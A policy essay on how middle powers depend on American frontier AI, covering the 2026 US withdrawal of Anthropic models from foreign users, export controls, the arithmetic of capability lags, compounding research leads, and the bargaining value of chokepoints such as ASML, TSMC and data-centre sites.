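In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test new models before release after all. Asked how long that would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

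A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to most users, but it leaves people who defend networks less time to prepare. Britain has one of the best-funded testing bodies in the world and close ties to American intelligence, but it still had to lobby to get its place back, and few other countries could expect to do better.

### Whether the United States meant to cut off its allies

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June episode that a producer state can end access within days, "without regard to alliances". Leicht agrees that the allies were powerless but doubts that the order had much to do with them. He thinks the administration was worried about cyber security at home and used export controls because they were the strongest measure available at short notice. On this reading, allied countries were "collateral damage", and the governments that protested were wrong to assume that the order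 was about them because it harmed them so much.

The order applied only to foreigners. Americans also lost both models in the first two weeks, which fits Leicht's account, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate its American customers from its foreign ones. When the government had time to choose who should get Mythos back, it chose only American organisations. This shows that it put them ahead of allies, though it doesn't prove hostility towards those allies.

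If Anthropic learned to check its customers' nationality, it could obey a similar order next time without affecting most Americans. Foreign users would then lose a protection they had in June, when millions of American customers also wanted Fable back.

The motive for a cutoff does not change its immediate effect. A bank in Frankfurt that loses the model protecting its network is equally exposed whether the cause is a trade dispute or a faulty safeguard. The motive would not matter to Pettit either, because he objects to the unchecked power itself.

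A country's options after losing access depend on whether the producer state cut it off deliberately. If a government withholds AI to win a concession, the other side can concede, refuse or make a threat of its own. If nobody in Washington was thinking about the country, there is no demand to meet. A threat to hold back chipmaking equipment, for instance, deters only officials who consider it before they act. A country might protect itself better against this kind of accident by getting its hospitals and cyber agencies onto the list of exempt organisations in advance.

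The accidental cut-off in June was short, as one might expect when the producer gains nothing by prolonging it. But a cut-off made for security reasons could last much longer than one made in a trade dispute, because no concession from Japan or Germany would make the models less dangerous. This is especially true if models become far better at hacking and warfare, as in the Chokepoint World of Winter-Levy and co-authors.

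### What holds a producer state back

Foreign sales give a producer state a reason not to cut off access. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable when it had to withdraw the model. It has agreed to supply its Claude models to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services in 56 countries. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. That concern may have shortened the ban, but it did not prevent it. The companies and their investors bear most of the cost of a ban, whereas officials would get the blame if a foreign attacker used an American model.

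Reliance on foreign staff is a less obvious restraint on cutting off access. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign nationals could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault, and that a permanent ban would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit. Lutnick's second letter restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees before any foreign government received it.

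Competition between American companies protects foreign customers only if they can still use another company's models. A customer who lost Fable on 12 June could switch to OpenAI, but two weeks later the US government was holding back OpenAI's newest models too. Chinese competition is a stronger check because the US government has no authority over Chinese suppliers. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that open models appeal to them because no country can suddenly ban their use. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

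Customers can easily leave a supplier only if another one offers a comparable model. They have alternatives for translation or office work, but not for the hardest cyber tasks, which are the abilities the US government most wants to restrict. Competition therefore does least to discourage the government from withholding the models that other countries would find hardest to replace.

The longer-term restraint is that each cut-off encourages other countries to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski make this argument and add that repeated coercion speeds up the process. They cite Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, but that took decades, and a president who fears a cyberattack this month has little reason to worry about a European laboratory that might open in 2030. Leicht goes further and says that no economic incentive truly binds the present administration. That seems slightly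 too strong, since the administration gave way after 19 days.

On this evidence, the third premise is true of closed models, and the US government has shown that it is willing to withhold them. But so far it has done so only briefly, with the newest models and for security reasons. It has not cut off a friendly country for months, or used access to AI to force one to change its policies.

### Encryption controls and COCOM

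The United States has failed before to cut off foreign access to a technology. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating in secret. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared free software that used them, and American companies complained about lost business. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls.

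Woodward and Rogoyski say that open-weight models raise the same problem, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The administration seems to accept this for now. Its secret framework explicitly does not restrict open models once a developer has released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Closed models are much easier to control because customers never receive a copy. Even someone who stole the weights would need many expensive chips to run them, whereas encryption software ran on an ordinary computer.

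Expertise is harder to contain because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, people who know how to build frontier systems can take that knowledge to another country. This could gradually weaken controls on closed models too, but only if that country has enough chips.

Encryption controls were more predictable than the current review of frontier AI. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, notes that American export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out what they had to do. Foreign buyers could also see roughly what they could buy. Nobody outside the current review can do that, which makes it hard for a health service to plan around a model it doesn't own.

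During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States needed its allies' agreement because several of them made similar goods and could have sold them instead. It doesn't need their agreement to cut off access to closed frontier models, since almost all the best ones are American. Chipmaking is closer to the Cold War case, because the Netherlands and Japan make equipment that American firms can't easily replace.

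A COCOM for AI would at least give some allies a say in which countries get which technology. The "trusted partners" idea discussed at the G7 would be a step in that direction. It would do nothing for countries outside the group, and Chatham House expects it to increase their fear of falling behind in capability and security.

### What China could withhold

China could restrict its own companies' models too. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might do so if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Compliance Week argues that China published the basis for controlling releases in 2023 and could extend it with a few additions, while the United States assembled its system within a month.

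Customers who use Alibaba's large Qwen 4 model through its API could lose access as suddenly as Fable's users did, but a ministry that had downloaded Kimi K3 would keep its copy.

A country can reduce the risk by subscribing to American models and keeping a Chinese open model in reserve. It would be in serious trouble only if both governments tightened their controls at around the same time. That is less likely than either doing so alone, but the two decisions would not be independent, because a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI could frighten both governments at once.

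## What a country loses by falling behind

The fourth premise is that a country without frontier AI loses a great deal. The American cut-off of June 2026 is poor evidence either way, because it lasted only 19 days and customers could fall back on older models. Most predictions of large losses concern AI that does not exist yet, so they rest on assumptions about how fast AI will improve and who will profit from it.

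### Absolute and relative loss

A country suffers an absolute loss if it ends up poorer or less safe than before. It suffers a relative loss if another state pulls further ahead of it, even while it grows richer itself. If Germany's income doubled while America's rose tenfold, Germany would have lost only in the relative sense.

If a country stays a fixed time behind the leader, faster growth widens the income gap between them. Suppose its income per head is always what the leader's was six months earlier. If both economies grow by 2 per cent a year, the leader is 1 per cent richer, a gap hardly anyone would notice. At 30 per cent a year, the leader is 14 per cent richer, but the follower still doubles its income in less than three years.

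In cyber security and war, a country that falls behind others can become less safe than it was before, because its safety depends on what its attackers can do. An exporter can also end up worse off than before if its foreign competitors have better tools, though its customers would gain from the competition.

### What a six-month lag amounts to

If a capability doubles every T months, a country L months behind trails by a factor of 2^(L/T). The table shows this factor for several lags.

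| Capability doubles every | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |

If progress is steady and the follower stays the same number of months behind, the ratio between the lengths of task that the leader's and follower's AI can handle stays the same, although the absolute gap grows. With a doubling time of 12 months and a lag of six, the leader's AI might handle 14-hour tasks when the follower's can handle ten-hour ones. A year later, the figures would be 28 and 20 hours. With the same lag, the ratio rises only if progress speeds up.

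There is some evidence that a lag of the same length now leaves a country further behind than it used to. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before models usually fail at it. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length at first seemed to double every seven months, but doubled about every 3.5 months among models released in 2024 and 2025. At the slower rate, models six months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and at the faster rate, 3.3 times as long. The tests cover only coding, which AI companies have worked on especially hard.

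*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American think tank RAND (Sytsma 2026), cites an estimate that better software alone doubles "effective compute" about every six months, so developers get results that would otherwise have needed twice as many chips. If AI took over the research, the doubling time might fall to one or two months. At one month, a country whose software was six months behind would need 64 times as many chips as the leader to match its results.

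These factors are easy to misread, because a model with 64 times the effective compute is not 64 times as useful. It may be no more useful for translating tax forms. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to build things. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if a factory needs 24 months to turn a new material into a product, learning about the material a few months late makes little difference. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

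A rough way to allow for this is to divide the lag by the time it takes to bring out a new product. A four-month lag is a sixth of a 24-month product cycle. If automated factories cut the cycle to four months, the same lag would put the follower a generation behind. Leicht expects leads to compound then, because the leader would test each product sooner and feed the results into the next design. Even now, the leader can gain some advantages without a factory, such as by launching a cyberattack or patenting a discovery before its rivals make it.

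AI capabilities also cannot grow exponentially forever. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect a country's capabilities to follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off as it runs short of electricity, water, chips or skilled workers. They have not yet tested this hypothesis with numbers. If they are right, a leading country could wait years for new power stations, which would give followers time to close the gap.

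### Whether a research lead compounds

So far the arithmetic has been based on a constant lag. Leicht thinks the lag will grow, because the leading companies can use their best models to build better ones and stop competitors from using those models for the same purpose. Anthropic already limits the use of Fable for frontier AI research. The leading companies can also spend their revenue on more data centres and learn from how customers use their products.

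The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from a METR investigation that Anthropic invited. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

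People still run the research and mostly use the models as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a person can work much faster without the whole company doing so.

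The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It relies on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate again as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about that.

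Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently thinks competitors could copy the methods if they knew them. That supports the view that AI know-how spreads easily, but it also gives the leaders a reason to publish less.

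Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace, while the follower keeps its old pace. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace, and the follower makes one year's worth. The gap grows from six months of progress to 18.

The best open-weight developers do not seem to have fallen further behind yet. Their lag on public tests showed no clear growth in 2026, so they must have sped up too. But METR's figure also reflects models that Anthropic had not released, and a comparison of public models misses any lead a company has in unreleased ones.

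### From automated research to a decisive strategic advantage

The largest predicted loss would follow if AI became able to do the slowest parts of AI research. Whoever had the best AI would then also improve it fastest, so a lead of a few months would widen by itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives this as one reason why the United States might get powerful AI well before other countries. Some researchers it cites think that being the only state with such AI might upset nuclear deterrence and give that state a decisive strategic advantage, which it could keep indefinitely.

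In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build superintelligence might automate over 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought admits that this is speculative. The outcome would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the rapid improvement lasted and how much the project could do without outside suppliers.

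The leader's need for outside suppliers gives other states some chance to intervene. Forethought suggests they could threaten war, or threaten to withhold parts for chipmaking, unless the leader shared its model. A government project would be harder to stop than a private one, because a company's own government can take the company over. Threats of war are also dangerous, because a state that expected to lose everything in a year would have a reason to attack now.

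*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the change in terms of international relations theory, as a move from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Every other country would suffer an enormous loss, though not from a lack of AI. The leader could keep the best models for itself and sell second-best ones to everyone else, so secure access to commercial models would not protect other countries. This danger therefore supports the complaint about having no say more than it supports the fourth premise.

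### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

A country might reach a similar position without threatening anybody, by growing faster. If the American economy is eight times as big as Britain's and both grow at the same constant rate, it will still be eight times as big in a century. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if the growth rate rose with output. AGI might cause this because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest.

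Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If one economy starts out twice the size of another, it is three times the size by the time it has doubled. By the time it has grown tenfold, the smaller economy has not yet doubled, and the larger is 11 times its size. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

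If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc, so the rest of the world could outgrow the United States, which has only about a quarter of world output. A country would need more than half to outgrow everyone else on its own. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that an end to trade might cut output by two-thirds everywhere. But a leading country that still had more than half of the world's remaining output could recover within a few years if its economy was doubling every year, and other countries would know this when they negotiated with it.

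Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, which is how Japan and later China caught up so fast. To prevent this copying, the US government would have to stop American companies from selling profitable products abroad, which would make Americans poorer in the short run. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to withhold technology together from authoritarian countries, in which case most middle powers would be inside the bloc.

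A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets will be easier to keep once AI does the research, because few or no humans would know anything worth leaking and a foreign government could not place a spy among the researchers. This is plausible for AI training methods, but much less so for robots and other goods, which a buyer can take apart.

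Sytsma's RAND model examines the same question with two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The most important equation is the one for the quality gap:

yearly change in quality gap = φ + λ × (quality gap) + β × (gap in use)

Here φ is the leader's head start, which fades after a set period, and β is how much a country learns from using AI widely. The value of λ matters most. With nothing else acting on it, the lead shrinks if λ is negative and compounds if λ is positive. At −0.25 it would halve in just under three years, and at 0.5 it would grow by 65 per cent a year.

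Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values for these and other quantities. In 20 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the two economies converged. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Even a three-month head start led to a gap that large in about 40 per cent of simulations. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer.

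These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma had to guess the ranges from which the values came. The cause of the extreme gaps is more informative. Of the 2,024 runs that ended in an extreme gap, 96 per cent had a positive λ, meaning that better AI directly sped up further AI progress. In nearly all the others, the leader kept turning its extra income into more hardware. Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response prevented a 100-fold gap in 12 per cent of cases where better AI directly sped up further progress, and in 93 per cent of cases where it did not.

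The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that each economy makes a single product. The second assumption probably makes dominance look easier than it would be, because it leaves out foreign suppliers the leader cannot do without, such as a Dutch company that makes machines it needs.

### Who captures the gains

Even if American companies build all the best AI, they may not get most of the money it makes. In a post on middle powers, Forethought argues that AI creates value only when combined with things like factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and that most of these are outside the United States. It adds that the makers of general-purpose technologies, which nearly every industry uses, often keep only a small part of the value, though it gives no figure.

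Suppose an AI system that costs $5 million to run lets a German machine-tool maker earn an extra $100 million a year. If only one company sells such a system, it might charge $80 million. If three companies sell systems that are about equally good, they will undercut each other until the price is closer to $5 million, and most of the gain stays in Germany. In either case, the German government can tax only the profit that is recorded in Germany.

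Competition at the frontier of AI was strong in late 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic about level. Forethought expects American AI to instruct workers in German factories on how to build better robots. This would spread technology to Germany, because the robots would be there and could help build the next generation.

This could fail if one laboratory pulled so far ahead that it could charge what it liked, which is more likely if a research lead compounds, or if American investors bought the factories. Leicht warns that owners could give up, for a few billion dollars now, assets that would have secured their country a place in the AI economy for decades. A German plant would stay in Germany, but its profits would go abroad. The factories also wouldn't help a country that had lost access to the AI, since a factory designed around a model it can no longer use might be worth less than an ordinary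 one.

### Slow adoption

Several scholars expect a lead in AI to matter less than how widely a country uses the technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that economic leadership has depended less on inventing technologies than on spreading them across many industries. Ding bases this argument on three industrial revolutions, according to Meacci's (2025) review of the book, *Technology and the rise of great powers*. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) lists his cases as Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but the United States used computers across more of its economy and stayed ahead overall.

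Ding expects AI to spread through economies over decades, a process that an interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026) calls a "diffusion marathon". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a similar view. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption of those products, and the later period when everyone else changes how they work. Good test results for a language model, which is a method, do not show that a product built on it, such as an AI code editor, is useful. According to a summary of their argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the later stages are slow because organisations change slowly and have to meet safety requirements.

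If this is right, a country loses very little by getting a model six months late, because its hospitals would have taken years to make full use of it anyway. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) accordingly says that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

But some groups adopt AI faster than others. AI companies use their own models within days, and METR's findings suggest that this is already speeding up their work. Attackers don't wait for safety approvals. So the two routes to a large loss that seem most serious, compounding research and superior cyber weapons, depend least on how quickly hospitals and factories adopt AI.

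Wide adoption also makes a later cut-off more harmful. Losing access to American models would barely affect a country that hardly uses AI, but it would cause serious trouble for one that had rebuilt its tax office and power grid around them. So a middle power that follows Leicht and Ball's advice grows richer but also makes the fourth premise truer. Following the advice may still be the better choice, but this risk is a reason to check whether an agency could run on something else before it comes to rely on a model.

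### Growing richer and losing independence

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Reed objected that falling behind does not sound like a catastrophe, because if American companies invent better and cheaper products, Europeans can buy them and their living standards rise. Leicht agreed about living standards, at least in the near term. But he worries that relative weakness could eventually make European countries sovereign in name only, because the United States could cut them off and they could do far less harm in return.

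Hirschman's reasoning about trade shows how a country could grow richer and still become more dependent on its AI supplier. Suppose the country produces $5 trillion a year, the supplier produces $30 trillion, and trade between them is worth $200 billion. That trade equals 4 per cent of the smaller economy and 0.7 per cent of the larger. If the smaller economy and the trade both double while the supplier's economy grows tenfold, the trade is still 4 per cent of the smaller economy but only 0.13 per cent of the larger. The smaller country is twice as rich, but the trade is now 30 times as large a share of its economy as of the supplier's, up from six times.

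But a country does not necessarily become dependent on another just because the other's economy is much larger. The American economy is already more than a hundred times as large as New Zealand's, and New Zealand still governs itself. It has kept nuclear-powered American warships out of its ports since the 1980s, though it lost its place in a military alliance as a result. Great powers usually have more important concerns than bullying their friends, and rivals who would benefit if they did. Leicht's argument is strongest if one state outgrows its rivals as well as its friends, and much weaker if the United States and China stay roughly level, because each would then have a reason to treat other countries well.

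With the AI available in December 2026, the fourth premise holds for cyber defence and perhaps for some businesses that compete directly with users of the best models. It does not yet hold for most of the economy, because adoption is incomplete and cheaper models are good enough. It would hold much more widely if advances in AI sped up further AI research for several years, and METR's findings make that more plausible than it was a year ago.

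### Poor states

Forethought's advice is mainly for rich democracies with some influence over AI. Sytsma's model assumes that the follower starts out level with the leader, but many real followers start behind. Income per head in the United States is already well over a hundred times that of Malawi, a gap that Sytsma treats as an extreme outcome. Widening it would change little for Malawi, where absolute gains and losses matter far more.

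Poor states would lose less than rich ones if someone cut them off from AI today, because they use less of it. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, and roughly a quarter of the world's population is offline. The more immediate problem for poor states is missing out on benefits they have never had. A clinic with no doctor could gain a great deal from a model that was a year out of date, and the price of such a model falls quickly. But the clinic would also need reliable power, a working connection and someone to act on the advice, all of which are much harder to get cheaply.

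Some developing countries could become poorer than they are now if they lose their exports of services. India earns around $200 billion a year from selling software and IT services abroad. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourced office work employ well over a million people and account for about 8 per cent of national output. Much of this work is answering customers, processing claims and writing routine code, which are among the first tasks companies give to AI agents.

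If an American insurer replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI agent, the Philippines loses income. Neither guaranteed access to the same model nor a national model would bring the customer back. The country is affected by the technology without having a say in its use, but this is not dependence. Some large exporters may adapt by selling AI-assisted services themselves. Tata Consultancy Services, which is providing Claude to 50,000 of its employees, seems to be trying this. It could keep its revenue and still hire far fewer graduates.

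Countries that have not yet built such an industry may have more to lose than India does. Selling office work to richer countries has been one of the few ways to grow without first building factories, ports and roads, and governments from Kenya to Bangladesh hoped to follow India's example. If AI does that work for less than a Kenyan worker earns, these countries will lose a chance to grow that their national accounts never recorded. They would also have to look for another source of foreign income from a weak position. Modern Diplomacy describes Latin American countries as already having overlapping technological, economic and security dependencies, and a government that relies on one power for loans, markets and AI will find it hard to refuse any single demand from that power.

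## What non-producer states can bargain with

The fifth premise is that non-producer states have nothing of equal weight to withhold in return. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories count against this, since American companies could not get advanced AI chips without them. But owning something the other side needs does not guarantee better terms, because the US government has some control over most of these assets, and a country that withheld one would usually hurt itself too.

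### How two sides divide the gains from a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties will share the gains from an agreement. If they can divide those gains as freely as money, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

Suppose an agreement to share AI is worth 100 in total. Without it, the producer would have 60 and the non-producer 10, so the agreement adds 30. If they split that gain equally, the producer ends up with 75 and the non-producer with 25. The table shows how the split changes if the non-producer finds a fallback model and then gains control of a chokepoint.

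| Situation | Producer's outside option | Non-producer's outside option | Added by the deal | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 to 25 |
| Non-producer has a fallback model | 60 | 25 | 15 | 67.5 to 32.5 |
| Non-producer also controls a chokepoint | 30 | 25 | 45 | 52.5 to 47.5 |
| Producer replaces the chokepoint | 60 | 25 | 15 | 67.5 to 32.5 |

If the deal is worth V and the outside options are P for the producer and N for the non-producer, the non-producer gets (V − P + N) / 2. It gains half a point for every point it adds to its own outside option or takes off the producer's. If the talks fail, though, the non-producer can still get some work done with a fallback model, while a chokepoint only makes the producer worse off.

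The example assumes that the non-producer loses nothing by closing the chokepoint. If it lost 30 too, its outside option would fall from 25 to −5, and the split would go back to 67.5 to 32.5. A chokepoint improves the non-producer's terms only if closing it would hurt the producer more than the non-producer.

Real negotiators don't know each other's outside options exactly, and the more patient side tends to get more than half of the gains. The formula is still useful for checking whether an asset gives a country any bargaining power.

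### The assets and who controls them

guywj passes on a list that Judith Dada published in The Economist after the Fable shutdown. It includes Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and German industrial data. The table adds Taiwan's chip factories and the size of a country's market. The replacement times are rough.

| Asset | Main holders | Time to replace | Reach of US law |
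|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands | Up to ten years | Strong, through American parts |
| Making advanced chips | Taiwan | Several years | Strong, through American equipment and design software |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | A few years | Strong, for the same reason |
| Chip materials | Japan | A few years | Partial |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Norway, Canada, Gulf states | About two years per large site | Strong over chips and American operators, none over the power supply |
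| Factories and industrial data | Germany, Japan, South Korea | Many years, perhaps fewer with advanced AI | Weak, until the factories run on American models |
| Market size | EU, Japan, India | No quick substitute | None, but tariffs can put pressure on the buyer |

ASML's position is about as strong as a chokepoint can be. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, find no current alternative to its best machines for the most advanced AI chips. Somebody who took one apart would learn about the components but would still lack ASML's suppliers and its experience of making everything work together. Former ASML engineers in China reportedly completed a prototype in 2025, and the Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Most experts think it could take a decade, according to Mint's *Has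 China obtained the world’s most important machine?*

But ASML's machines contain American technology. Their light source comes from San Diego, as Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. The US government can therefore forbid ASML to sell them to China under its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that companies abroad make with American technology. The US cannot use the rule to force ASML to sell to anyone, but if the Dutch stopped deliveries, it could withhold the American parts, and ASML would have no machines to sell.

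A Dutch embargo would also take a long time to work. ASML had built 340 of its most advanced machines by mid-2026 and retired 26 of them, according to The Economist's version of the same article. It makes about 70 a year, so a year without deliveries would stop chipmakers from adding about a fifth to their stock, but their existing machines would keep running. Ending maintenance would hurt chipmakers sooner, because ASML's engineers work inside their factories. TSMC in Taiwan, ASML's largest customer, would be hurt first. ASML would suffer too, because Europe provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to Casteels.

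### How the Netherlands fared against the United States

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested ASML's value as leverage by interviewing former American and Dutch officials. From 2022 to 2024, the two governments negotiated over ASML's sales of immersion lithography machines to China. These machines are an older type that can still print fairly advanced circuits. The US restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022 and pressed its allies to follow. The Dutch agreed privately in January 2023, announced controls that June and let ASML keep shipping under licence for several more months. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29 per cent in 2023.

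American companies accepted restrictions before ASML did, which gave ASML time to sell more machines. This was less of a concession to the Dutch than it seems, because both governments had agreed the timetable in advance and the Dutch revoked the licences after the US complained about the shipments. The US could have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Officials said they held back mainly because they valued the alliance, and no American interviewee mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

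This is good evidence that owning a chokepoint does not make others fear the owner, but weaker evidence that a threat would fail. The Netherlands was protecting export sales rather than something essential, and it never threatened to cut off American customers. The officials also worked for President Biden, who made a point of repairing alliances. An administration that valued allies less would have had less reason to wait.

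Dylan concludes that a country needs three things for real leverage: an asset the other side cannot easily replace, less to lose from a break than the other side, and the ability to withstand retaliation for long enough. ASML clearly gives the Netherlands only the first.

In 2026 the Dutch were still resisting American demands rather than making their own. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict exports of ASML's immersion machines to China and their servicing there. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* says China imported about 90 of these machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, raised his concerns directly with President Trump. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* warns that China may retaliate against the Dutch if they give way.

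### Chips, memory and materials

Losing TSMC's factories would hurt American AI companies even more than losing ASML's machines, because a halt would stop the supply of new chips almost at once. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese invasion, so it could hardly threaten the US. The US can also influence whom TSMC supplies. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC's American plants will gradually weaken Taiwan's bargaining position further.

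South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead in high-bandwidth memory, but the American company Micron also makes it. If South Korea stopped exports, the shortage would be severe but temporary. Micron would have a strong incentive to expand, but it could not replace the Korean supply quickly because a new chip plant takes years to build.

In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of chemicals that chipmakers need. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but South Korea remained aware of the risk. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use or threaten to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. In the invented case, this switch to other suppliers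 is the move from 47.5 back to 32.5.

### Energy, factories and customers

Countries can bargain with energy and building sites because AI companies need data centres faster than they can get power for them at home. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the countries that host these data centres will help decide who controls AI and how people use it. Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. In September 2026 Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned that this small share gave others a bargaining chip against Europe (Stan, 2026).

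Hosting alone gives a country limited influence. One gigawatt is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, and a company can build its next site elsewhere. A host can cut the power, but that would also stop any services its own people get from the site. Hosting also brings new risks. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, according to Gupta.

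States can bargain with their factories, which are hard to move. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht compares advanced AI to a multiplier. If it makes every factory several times as productive, a country with many factories gains most. China has more industrial capacity than the United States, so the US would need either much better models or allies with factories to keep up. Germany or Japan could offer their industrial capacity in return for access to models and military protection.

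This argument is strongest while the race between the US and China is close and factories take years to build. If AI let the US build automated factories quickly, it would need German ones much less. Industrial data could lose value before factories do, because robots can produce more of it wherever they work. China has over 90 centres that collect training data for humanoid robots, compared with fewer than ten in Europe, according to The Indian Express's *In the AI ‘robogym,’ machines train to be more like humans*.

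A government with a large market can bargain by withholding access to its customers. Public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, according to Brookings. But a government that keeps out the best AI also deprives its own companies of it. Leicht says the European market used to be attractive enough for technology companies to accept costly rules, but that this has recently begun to change. The US government can also discourage other governments from restricting access to their markets. In Key4Biz's *Caffarra (Eurostack): Un pacco il pacchetto EU su sovranità digitale*, the economist Cristina Caffarra says US tariff threats helped remove "buy European" measures from an EU package on digital sovereignty in 2026. Some member states had also opposed the measures.

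### Compute-for-access deals

In a compute-for-access deal, a country helps an AI company build a data centre quickly by offering a site, permits and a power connection. The company or a cloud provider pays for construction. In return, the company guarantees the country access parity, meaning that its users get the same models at the same time as users in the United States. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that such deals were the best general method anyone had found for securing access.

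The companies want more capacity to serve customers, and they have reasons to put some of it abroad. Americans increasingly object to data centres near their homes, and a company with sites in several countries is less exposed to any one government. Forethought adds that foreign sites would give a company more leverage in disputes with Washington. But companies can't wait long. Leicht's benchmark for building a large data centre is 18 to 24 months, and he thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt in one to two years would have a good chance of a deal. The EU opened a tender for its own AI gigafactories in July 2026 and expects the first to start running around mid-2028, which is close to Leicht's 24-month limit.

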